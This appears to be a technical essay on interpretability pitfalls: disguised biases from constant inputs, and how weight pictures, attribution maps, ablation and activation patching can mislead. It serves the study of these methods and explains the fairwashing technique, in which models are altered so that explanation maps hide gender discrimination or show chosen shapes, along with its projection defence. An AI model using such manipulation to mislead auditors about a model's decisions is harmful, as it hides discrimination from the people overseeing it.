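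This removes the misleading border from a weight picture, but it also removes the information we'd need if the border changed. The units below all compute x + 10 on the training data and have the same pattern.

| Weight on z | Bias term | Pattern for z | Output at x = 0, z = 3 | Output at x = 0, z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 100 | −290 | 0 | 10 | 110 |

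The correction also can't detect a direction that doesn't vary. With one column for men and one for women, adding 10 to both weights doesn't change the pattern, because the two columns' covariances cancel. Each column can still have a sizeable entry in the pattern, so there isn't even a zero to hint at the problem.

Whether to look at the pattern or the filter depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues want to know where a brain signal originates, and they imagine a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon needs the pattern instead. Someone who wants to know how the output will respond to a change in an input needs the filter, and a large weight on an input with a zero in the pattern is a reason to examine that input more closely.

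Skycak, in *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment*, came to a similar distinction informally. The weights of a small MNIST network looked like random noise even though it classified digits properly. Skycak then averaged all the pictures in the dataset, weighting each by how active a given unit was, and the results looked much more like digits. This average equals

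average picture + (covariance of pixel and activation) ÷ (average activation),

so it is Haufe's pattern, rescaled and laid over the average digit. Skycak's explanation is that training refines the weights only for the tiny part of picture space that digits occupy. The noisy pictures still describe the network's behaviour outside it, and Skycak argues that adding one of them to a digit could fool the network.

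Researchers are still working on how to make linear weights easier to interpret. In *Improving Clinical Interpretability of Linear Neuroimaging Models through Feature Whitening*, Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026) removed the correlation between matching regions in the left and right halves of the brain before fitting the classifier, and did the same for grey matter and fluid within each region. For bipolar disorder, the score for separating patients from healthy people only fell from 76.4 to 76.2, where 50 is chance, but four of the seven top-ranked measures changed, and the ranking agreed better with earlier clinical findings. For schizophrenia, the agreement was still not statistically significant. The method can't handle a constant input because it starts by dividing each measure by its standard deviation, which is zero for a constant.

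### Redundant units in hidden layers

Inside a network, exact constants are less common than activations that are combinations of one another. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how much freedom this gives the weights. Suppose the activations f₁, f₂, … of a layer satisfy

c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … = 0

on every training example. A unit in the next layer can then add any multiple of c₁, c₂, … to its incoming weights without changing its sum. Every unit in the next layer can choose its own multiple, so each such dependence frees as many parameters as the next layer has units.

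Bushnaq and colleagues treat the bias term as the weight on an extra activation that is always 1. An activation that is always 3 is three times this extra one, so the two are linearly dependent. The same applies to raw inputs. The fully connected MNIST network that Izmailov and colleagues used has 256 units in its first hidden layer, so the 67 constant pixels leave at least 67 × 256 = 17,152 of its 200,960 first-layer parameters free. About 8.5% of a picture of those weights would therefore be arbitrary, even before counting other dependences between pixels.

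To get rid of this arbitrariness, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrite the weights:

1. Keep enough units to reconstruct all the others on the training data.
2. Write each redundant unit as a combination of the kept ones.
3. Add its outgoing weights, multiplied by the coefficients of that combination, to the outgoing weights of the kept units.
4. Set the redundant unit's own outgoing weights to zero.

The next layer receives the same sums as before on all the training data, and the redundant units are disconnected. In the example, z is 3 times the always-1 activation. If we keep the always-1 activation, step 3 adds 3w to the bias term, giving b = 10 and w = 0, so the disguised bias is now visible in the bias term.

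We could equally keep z and disconnect the bias term. With w = 10/3 and b = 0, the network gives the same outputs on the training data but is more sensitive to a change in z than the original. The rewritten network therefore describes what the original does on the training data, but its behaviour elsewhere depends on which units we happened to keep.

Bushnaq and colleagues recognise that the freed weights might affect outputs on other data. They argue that weight decay pushes the weights in unvarying directions towards zero, so new variation in those directions would not affect a regularised network's output. This holds for an input that is always zero, but only partly for z. Decay on both w and b leaves them at about 3 and 1, so the output still rises by about 3 when z goes from 3 to 4.

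Activations in real networks are rarely exactly dependent, so Bushnaq and colleagues extend the argument to directions that vary little. If the activations along some direction have a typical size of 0.001, changing the weight on it by 10 changes the next unit's sum by about 0.01. A large weight there would barely affect the training outputs. If the activation in that direction later reached 1, the same change in the weight would change the sum by 10.

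### Interference weights

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have studied another kind of connection that looks important in the weights but does little on real data. A language model has far more features (recognisable properties such as "this text is in Chinese") than dimensions to store them in, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. Multiplying out the weights between two features gives the strength of their connection, or virtual weight. Overlap can make this large even for unrelated features. For example, if three features share a plane at angles of 120 degrees, each has a virtual weight of −0.5 to the other two, even if the model only needs to pass each one through unchanged. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained pairs of small artificial models from different random starts.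 In the simplest setup, the useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing this weight changes the model's predictions about a thousandth as much as removing the weights from "IN" that affect predictions most, and it improves the loss.

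Deleting the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.4. Deleting the smallest 70% instead raised it much more, so size is a poor guide to a weight's importance here too. Size is still of some use, since for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights point to pieces of Chinese characters and are among the most helpful.

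The closest match to a constant input is a pair of features that are never active together. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, many virtual weights were unused for this reason across millions of tokens. Like a weight on a pixel that is always zero, a weight between two such features makes no difference on that data, whatever its value.

The "utions" weight is different, because "IN" is present in some texts and absent in others. The training data provide evidence against this weight, but it remains because the model can't remove it without disturbing useful connections that share the same dimensions. A weight on a constant input can be removed without such disturbance, because its contribution can move to the bias term with no change in training loss. The two weights would also score differently. Deleting the weight of 3 on z without adjusting the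 bias term would lower every output by 9, so a disguised bias would rank among the most helpful weights in the network.

Olah and colleagues think safety research can probably ignore most interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced and ask readers to treat their whole note with low confidence. They mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If that's right, deleting the weights from the analysis has the same drawback as Haufe's correction, because it makes the description of ordinary behaviour clearer but leaves out connections that matter on unusual inputs.

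One feature in the small transformer has something close to a disguised bias. It is active mainly on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and Turner and colleagues found that the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum. The model has no bias terms, so this sum partly acts as one. Someone reading only the direct weights would conclude that the feature tracks position. It barely does on the 271 stretches of text the researchers measured, but it could start to if a different kind of text changed the attention so that the two contributions no longer cancelled.

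## Why attribution maps mislead

A picture of weights covers one layer at a time, so in a deep network it can't show how an input affects the final output. Attribution methods instead take a single prediction and give each input a score for how much it contributed. For a photograph, software usually displays the scores as a heat map with one value per pixel, called an attribution map or saliency map. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a model with d inputs has d unknown scores but only one prediction to explain, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Each method adds its own requirements to select one set. Depending on those requirements, common methods can give the same constant input a score of 3, 9 or 0.

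### Four ways to score an input

The unit in the running example computes x + 3z + 1, where z is 3 in every training example and x averages 0. We want to explain its output of 12 when x = 2 and z = 3.

The simplest score is the gradient, which is how fast the output rises as an input increases. In a linear model, the gradient is the input's weight, so x scores 1 and z scores 3.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the input's value. This gives x a score of 2 and z a score of 9. The scores add up to 11, and the bias term supplies the remaining 1.

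Both scores can miss an important input if the function flattens out. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input:

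score of input i = (value of i − baseline value of i) × (average slope for i along the line).

The scores always add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline, a property called completeness. In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so each feature's score is its weight times its difference from the baseline. With a baseline of all zeros, x scores 2 and z scores 9. If the baseline is the training average, which is 0 for x and 3 for z, x still scores 2 but z scores 3 × (3 − 3) = 0.

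Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For a model, the method starts with all the inputs hidden and reveals them one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change in output when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The user must choose what replaces the hidden inputs, commonly by filling in values from a background dataset and averaging the outputs. If the background is the training data, the unit's average output starts at 10. Revealing z replaces a 3 with a 3, so the output doesn't change, while revealing x adds 2. If every background value is zero, the output starts at 1 and revealing z adds 9.

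The table shows the score of z in this unit and in two others that give the same output on every training example. The last two rows show what happens if z changes.

| | x + 3z + 1 | x + 10 | x − 2z + 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | 9 | 0 | −6 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 9 | 0 | −6 |
| Integrated gradients, training-mean baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
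| Shapley value, all-zero background | 9 | 0 | −6 |
| Shapley value, training data as background | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in output if z rises from 3 to 4 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Change in output if z falls from 3 to 0 | −9 | 0 | 6 |

All of these scores are calculated correctly. The gradient predicts the effect of raising z by 1. The other scores depend on a baseline, and as Sarpong and Commey put it, "different baselines answer different questions". The scores with a zero baseline measure how much the output would lose if z fell to 0. The scores based on training data measure how far the current value of z moves the output from what is typical, which is zero because z has its usual value.

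### What a score of zero means

A reader who sees the zero may wrongly conclude that the model ignores z. Most methods that use a baseline follow a rule called missingness, under which an input equal to its baseline value must score 0. With a training-mean baseline, z therefore scores 0 whatever the model is. Another common rule requires a score of 0 for any input that the model doesn't depend on, but an input can also score 0 in a model that depends on it heavily. One misreading that Sarpong and Commey found in published work is that an input's score is how much the prediction would change if the input rose by one unit. For z the true change is 3, so both 9 and 0 are wrong on that reading.

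In a nonlinear model, even a zero from every method in the table isn't reassuring. Suppose the model is

x + 10 + 10 × ReLU(z − 3.5).

At z = 3 the ReLU's input is −0.5, so the last term is zero, as it is everywhere on the line from z = 0 to z = 3. All six scores are therefore 0, yet raising z to 4 adds 5 to the output. Training can easily leave a unit like this in a network. If a unit's sum is negative on every training example, no gradient passes back through it, and its incoming weights keep their initial values.

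A constant input can also affect the output by multiplying another input. Sarpong and Commey compute integrated gradients for the product x₁x₂ when both inputs are 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets an attribution of ½, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Suppose the first input is a switch that was on in every training example. Any baseline from the training data then has the switch on, so the switch gets an attribution of 0, although turning it off would set the output to 0.

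Background data don't guarantee a zero attribution when the constant is a combination of inputs. In the earlier example with one column for men and one for women, adding 10 to both weights and subtracting 10 from the bias term left every output in the data unchanged. But if half of the background examples are men, the Shapley value of the men's column rises by 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 for a man, and the value of the women's column falls by 5. The attributions change because the method fills in each column separately, so it also evaluates the model on inputs marked as both man and woman, or as neither.

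The conditional Shapley value is an alternative that averages only over examples that match the inputs revealed so far. It never evaluates the model on combinations that don't occur, so two models that agree on all the data always get the same conditional values. That removes the arbitrary 5 and −5, but it also means we can't use the scores to anticipate errors on a form with neither box ticked. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing dispute over which version to prefer. One side argues that conditional values confuse association with causation, and the other argues that filling in inputs separately tests the model where no data exist. For a single constant input like z, both versions give 0 if the training data are the background.

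### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested what happens to attribution maps when a constant enters the inputs and the bias terms cancel it. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If m is the list of amounts added to the pixels (here all −1) and w is the list of a first-layer unit's weights, the only change is to replace the unit's bias term b with b − w·m. The unit's sum is then

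w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b,

exactly as before. Both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly and give identical outputs for matching pictures. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also give identical maps, a requirement they call input invariance.

The two networks have the same weights, so their gradient maps were identical. Their maps from Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through each ReLU, were also identical. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros failed because they gave different maps for the two networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs layer by layer in proportion to weight times value, also failed. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of a picture, passed or failed depending on the method it averaged.

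Integrated gradients passed the uniform-shift test with a black picture as the baseline, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest brightness in the dataset, which fell by 1 along with everything else. The same baseline failed when they added a checkerboard instead, because a uniformly black picture doesn't contain the checkerboard. The squares showed up in the maps although they had no effect on any prediction.

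They then worked backwards from the map they wanted. Gradient times input produces a chosen picture s for a particular digit if the shift is

m = s ÷ gradient − x,

pixel by pixel. They chose a drawing of a cat and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline.

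Kindermans and colleagues didn't try a baseline equal to the average training picture, but it would have passed all these tests. Adding a cat to every picture also adds it to the average, so subtracting the average from a picture removes the cat. They recommend a similar fix, normalising the data to undo the shift, but warn that this won't work for every other transformation.

The underlying problem is that gradient times input depends on where the input's scale places zero. Suppose a room is at 20 °C in every training example and the weight on temperature is 0.5 per degree. Gradient times input is then 10. In kelvins, the same room is at 293.15, so gradient times input is about 147, and the bias term is lower by about 137 to compensate. The gradient is 0.5 on both scales, but it depends on the size of the unit. For a length of 3 metres, a gradient of 3 per metre becomes 0.03 per centimetre,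 while gradient times input is 9 in either unit.

Ordinary preprocessing can cause such shifts even when nobody intends to manipulate a map. In raw MNIST, gradient times input gives a blank pixel a score of 0 whatever its weight. After the usual normalisation, the pixel's value is no longer 0, so its score depends on its weight. For a first-layer unit's sum, the method then assigns the always-blank pixels about 92% of whatever plain gradient descent added to the effective bias, because their weights store that share.

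An attribution method can satisfy input invariance without showing whether the training data determined a weight. The two networks in the experiment are the same function with relabelled inputs, so they respond identically to any change in the picture, including changes that never occurred in training. By contrast, the units x + 3z + 1 and x + 10 respond differently when z changes. The gradient satisfies input invariance, but it gives z a score of 3 in the first unit and 0 in the second.

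Two further methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, also passed, the latter even with the cat. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, built them by applying Haufe's correction, which replaces weights with covariances, to each unit of a deep network. They treat bias terms as constant inputs and set their contribution to 0, the value that the correction gives any constant in a linear unit. For ReLU units they use a different formula, which averages over the examples where the sum is positive but subtracts the average sum over all examples. Before rescaling, this gives a constant input c a value of

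c × (average of the positive sums − average of all sums),

which is usually not zero. A constant input could therefore still appear in these maps unless someone recognises it and removes it by hand.

### Scoring the bias terms as well

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that attribution maps mislead partly because they contain too few numbers. A linear model with D inputs has D weights and a bias term, but a map has only D scores. They prove that, in general, no map can have two desirable properties at once, completeness and weak dependence. They define completeness as being able to recover the output from the map and the input. Weak dependence requires the map to stay the same throughout any region where the network is linear.

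Integrated gradients has the first property but not the second. In the paper's example, the function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking reverses even though the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both points.

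Their solution, FullGrad, gives scores to the bias terms too. Because a ReLU network without bias terms scales its output in proportion to its inputs, the output equals the sum of gradient times input over all the inputs. Treating each bias term as the weight on an extra input of 1 extends this to networks with bias terms:

output = sum of (input × its gradient) + sum of (bias term × its gradient).

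For x = 2 and z = 3, the three units in the table give:

- x + 3z + 1: 2 from x, 9 from z and 1 from the bias term
- x + 10: 2 from x, 0 from z and 10 from the bias term
- x − 2z + 16: 2 from x, −6 from z and 16 from the bias term.

Each line adds up to 12 and correctly describes how that unit stores its constant. FullGrad therefore shows the disguised bias next to the explicit one, but the three units still get different scores, and we can't tell from the training data which is right. The data do determine the total for z and the bias term, which is 10 in every case. But to compute that total, we must already know that z is constant, and we can't learn this from the formula.

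In a deep network, the contribution of the bias terms varies with the input, because a bias term reaches the output only through active units and different inputs activate different units. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the bias part of a network's output was enough to classify more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Guessing would get about 1%, since the dataset has 100 classes.

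A constant input's gradient changes from one picture to the next even though its value doesn't, so its attribution score can change too. A blank corner pixel might score highly for sevens and not for ones because the units connected to it are active for sevens. As with the dark borders in weight pictures, this wouldn't mean that the network had learned to check whether the corner is empty.

Srinivas and Fleuret also count what they call implicit biases, such as the stored averages in batch normalisation, a kind of layer that rescales activations. They found that these were often much larger than the explicit bias terms in practical networks. The exact formula gives a separate score for every bias term, which is too many to inspect, so they combine the scores into one heat map. They take absolute values, rescale each layer's maps, enlarge them to the size of the picture and add them up.

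In their tests, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad's condensed map ranked lowest changed the output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by the other methods. But the map's values no longer add up to the output, and the map leaves out bias terms in layers that have no spatial layout. Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. In the unit x + 100z − 290, z contributes 300 and the bias term contributes −290. These add up to 10, but their absolute values add up to 590. Wang and colleagues note that nobody had yet worked out how to adapt FullGrad to tables or text.

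### Models with the same outputs and different maps

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that a classifier's outputs on the data barely constrain its gradient map. They assume that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional input space, where d is much smaller than D. For any classifier with bounded gradients and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same output everywhere on the surface, and so has the same training, validation and test loss, but whose gradient map is close to the target. If the gradients and the target values all lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference between the map and the target is at most d/D. For 784-pixel pictures on a 20-dimensional surface, this bound is about 0.026.

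The proof works by adding a term that is zero on the surface but has any slope we like in the directions leading away from it. The running example is the simplest case. The data lie on the line z = 3, and every model of the form

x + 10 + λ(z − 3)

gives the same outputs on that line. The gradient for z is λ, which we can choose freely, while the gradient for x has to be 1. Setting λ to 3 gives x + 3z + 1, and setting it to 0 gives x + 10. For a curved surface, Anders and colleagues construct such a term on small patches and blend the patches together. The d directions along the surface keep their gradients, and the other D − d directions can have any gradients at all. When d is small, nearly the whole map is therefore open to choice.

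Their credit example shows how someone could exploit this. A bank scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income (rescaled to a similar size), with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The model discriminates severely against women, and the gradient map makes this obvious. The bank then adds a third input, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for everyone, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on tax.

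A man with an income of 1 will have paid 0.4 in tax. For him, gradient times input gives 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for tax. The two financial scores still add up to 0.1, as income alone did before, but gender's share of the total absolute score falls from 90% to about 0.1%. On the map, the bank now appears to decide almost entirely on financial grounds.

The large attribution scores do reflect a real property of the new model, its sensitivity to the tax rate. Suppose the rate falls to 39%. For an income of 1, the financial part of the model's score jumps from 0.1 to 400.1 − 390 = 10.1. Before the change, the model gives the man an approval probability of 73% and a woman with the same income 31%. After it, both are above 99.9%. If the rate rises to 41% instead, both fall below 0.1%. The new model is as discriminatory as the old one and also fails as soon as the tax rate changes.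 Someone who reads only the map would see signs of the tax-rate problem but miss the discrimination.

Anders and colleagues also manipulated image classifiers, using MNIST, FashionMNIST (a similar dataset of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They couldn't write down the altered network directly, so they trained it to match the original network's outputs while producing maps in the shape of the number 42. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the new maps scored about 0.8 against the target. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, so the two networks agreed closely, but not exactly as they do in the theorem. A single altered network produced the 42 for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, and the 42 also appeared in the maps of test pictures not used for training.

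An honest developer's network has a milder form of the same problem. Training doesn't determine the gradients in directions that lead away from the data. Anders and colleagues describe these gradients as essentially random and think this explains some of the noise in ordinary gradient maps.

### Projecting the map onto the data

Their remedy, which they call a tangent-space projection, keeps only the part of the map that lies along the surface. In the credit example, this removes the part of the weights that points along (0, 0.4, −1). The original weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) become about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and the manipulated weights become exactly the same. Gender again has by far the largest score. A small part of income's score moves to tax because the two always change together in the data.

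For pictures, nobody knows the surface in advance, so the researchers estimated it. The method that needs less computation fits a flat d-dimensional patch through a picture's nearest neighbours in the training set. This worked for MNIST and FashionMNIST, but the pictures in CIFAR-10 were too far apart, so they trained an autoencoder and calculated which directions its reconstructions can move in. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They call the estimate "expensive and challenging" for datasets as large as ImageNet.

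With the projection, the original and manipulated networks had similar, less noisy maps. Anders and colleagues also trained a network to manipulate the projected maps directly, as an attacker who knew about the projection might. This was much less successful, though the defence depends on how accurately the surface is estimated.

Projection also has the same drawback as Haufe's correction, and more computing power won't remove it. In the running example, projection reduces the map to 1 for x and 0 for z, whatever λ is. We can't use that map to work out what happens at z = 4, because doing so requires the part of the gradient that projection discards. In the credit example, the discarded part has a length of about 0.04 in the original model and about 1,077 in the manipulated one, and that increase would have been a clear warning.

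### False positives and what to report

Work since then has continued in both directions, with new corrections based on the data and proposals for better reporting. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend Haufe's correction to individual predictions of nonlinear models. Their concern is inputs like the heartbeat sensor in the earlier example, which they call suppressor variables. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

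1. Fit a linear model that imitates the network near the example in question, using an existing method such as the gradient or KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values.
2. Apply this linear model to real training examples, giving more weight to those near the example.
3. Score each input by its covariance with the linear model's output, divided by the variance of that output plus a small constant for stability.

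In one example, a model receives three inputs, s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, where s₁ and s₂ are signals and d is a disturbance. It must predict whether the two signals have the same sign. The best classifier uses the third input to remove the disturbance from the other two. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is −1, the gradients for the three inputs are proportional to −1, 2 and 3, so the input that contains only the disturbance gets the largest score. PatternLocal gives that input a score of zero because its covariance with the linear model's output is proportional to −1 − 2 + 3 = 0. The score is exactly zero only if the nearby examples have the same covariances as the whole dataset, which won't hold if the neighbourhood is very small.

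Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently beat other methods on a benchmark of artificial images where they knew in advance which pixels mattered. The method computes covariances from the training data, so that data must be representative.

Like Haufe's original correction, PatternLocal gives z a score of zero. PatternLocal defines a false positive as a high score for an input with no statistical relation to the target. By that definition, the gradient's score of 3 is a false positive, even though it correctly predicts how the model's output will change when z rises by 1.

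Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey sorts existing attribution methods by five choices that people often leave unstated, such as the baseline, the path from it to the input, and what it means for an input to be absent. It mainly covers research up to the end of 2024, so PatternLocal falls outside its scope. They conclude that every method makes assumptions, and they offer a checklist of ten things to report, including the exact output, what counts as an input, the baseline or background data, how the method fills in missing inputs, and which known failures might apply. Following the checklist would settle many apparent disagreements about z, since a reader who knows the baseline can see why one study reports 9 and another 0.

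Two items on the list are tests of the map, and a misleading score for a constant input can pass both. One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. A gradient map that shows frozen weights will change, because the test replaces those weights too. The test shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that the data determined them.

The other item is a measure of faithfulness, such as deleting the highest-scoring inputs and checking that the output changes as expected. To delete an input, we have to replace it with something. Replacing z with 0 lowers the output by 9, which confirms the score from a zero baseline, but replacing it with the training average changes nothing, which confirms the score of 0. Sarpong and Commey warn that such tests depend on the replacement value. Retraining the network without the deleted inputs, which some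 researchers prefer, doesn't help either, because the new network can store the whole constant in its bias terms and do just as well without z.

None of the ten checklist items covers which inputs were constant throughout the training or background data. A study could therefore follow the whole checklist and report a score of 0 for a sensor without telling readers that the sensor never varied and that the model's output depends on it.

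## What ablation and patching miss or create

Researchers who want stronger evidence than an attribution map provides often change one of the network's activations and measure the effect on the output. In an ablation, they replace the activation with a value that does not depend on the current input. In activation patching, they replace it with its value from a specific other input. Both methods can miss a constant, and some patches produce effects that never occur in the network without intervention.

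### Ablating a component that always outputs 9

Think of 3z in the unit x + 3z + 1 as a separate component. Since z is 3 throughout the training data, this component always outputs 9. The common ablations give different results:

- Zero ablation replaces the 9 with 0, so the unit's output falls by 9.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. That is also 9, so nothing changes.
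- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, which is 9 again.
- Optimal ablation, described in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), uses whichever constant gives the lowest loss. The unit already fits every label, so the best constant is 9.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A constant output has no deviation, so mean ablation leaves it unchanged.

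If mean ablation has no effect, the component isn't helping the model tell these inputs apart. We still can't delete it without adding 9 to the bias term. If zero ablation has a large effect, the rest of the network relies on the component's output, but that output may not depend on the input. *Thinking Sparks!* similarly treats its own zero ablations as evidence only of "necessity under complete removal".

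Neither ablation shows how the component would respond to a new value of z. The three components below give identical results until z changes.

| Component | Output at z = 3 | Effect of zero ablation | Effect of mean ablation | Effect of raising z to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3z | 9 | −9 | 0 | +3 |
| 9 | 9 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 − 2z | 9 | −9 | 0 | −2 |

Ignoring constants can be useful. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and resample ablation partly because they keep whatever is constant across the chosen prompts, such as general grammar processing, and so isolate the task under study. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* leaves the activation at the first position unchanged even under zero ablation, because it is the same for every input. This avoids damage unrelated to the task, but the experiment can't show how much the model depends on that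 constant. Replacing a language model's unusually large, nearly constant activations with their means has the same limitation.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a possible real example. Mean ablation of a small transformer's first layer raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the paper suggests the layer effectively acts as a bias term. Both errors are tiny, but the error doubled, so the layer may also carry a little information.

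Another problem with zero ablation is that zero may be an unusual value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later layers rescale this total according to its size. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that zero ablation changed the size of the total more than other ablations did. Removing a large constant can therefore also rescale every other component's contribution, and this rescaling then accounts for part of the measured effect.

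However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero ablation was significantly less damaging than mean ablation in image networks. A likely reason is that many ReLU units output 0 for most pictures. If a unit outputs 0 for 90% of pictures and 10 for the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes.

### Patching a direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". We store one component's activation from that run and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling locations. Patching a component that outputs 9 on both prompts has no effect, as in resample ablation.

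Language models often seem to represent a property as a direction, a weighted combination of many activations, so researchers may patch only that direction. If h is the current list of activations, h′ is the stored list and v is a direction of length 1, then

patched h = h + ((h′ − h)·v)v.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction v along which patching changes the output as intended. For this to work, the activation along v must differ between the two inputs and must affect the output. Makelov and colleagues show that v can get these two properties from unrelated parts, one that varies but is disconnected from the output, and a dormant direction that could change the output but barely varies across the examples compared.

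Their smallest example has an input x, three hidden units and one output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from x = 5.

| What we patch | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
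| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The halfway direction is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The stored activations differ from the current ones by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). The patch raises h₂ to 2, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores x along v, although h₂ is zero for every input.

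The dormant unit is a constant input of zero to the output unit, so gradient descent would leave its weight at its starting value. If that value had been −2, the same patch would give 1 − 4 = −3, and if it had been 0, the patch would give 1. The network would compute x correctly in all these cases, so the result of the patch depends on a weight that the data never determined. In a large model, a direction that is dormant on one set of prompts may vary elsewhere in the training data, and gradient descent can then change its weights.

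### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 Small with unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone. The right ending is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that components in layers 7 and 8 signal which name came first, and components in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to choose the name. The MLP in layer 8, a block of ordinary units between these two groups of components, made no significant contribution.

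They measured the difference between the model's scores (logits) for the right name and the wrong one. On average it was about 3.5, which means odds of roughly 33 to 1. They then patched between sentences in which the two names had swapped places, and computed

1 − (difference after patching ÷ difference before).

A result of 0% means no change, and 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name. Above 100% it prefers the wrong name, and below 0% it prefers the right name more strongly than before. (The conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), has the same figures, but its table caption describes the scale backwards.)

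| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at the last word | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared without the part of the direction that is disconnected from the MLP's output, even though patching that part alone has no effect. Such parts are easy to find because the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations feed only 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 independent directions that don't affect the outputs. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers,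 so finding such a direction isn't evidence that training created it.

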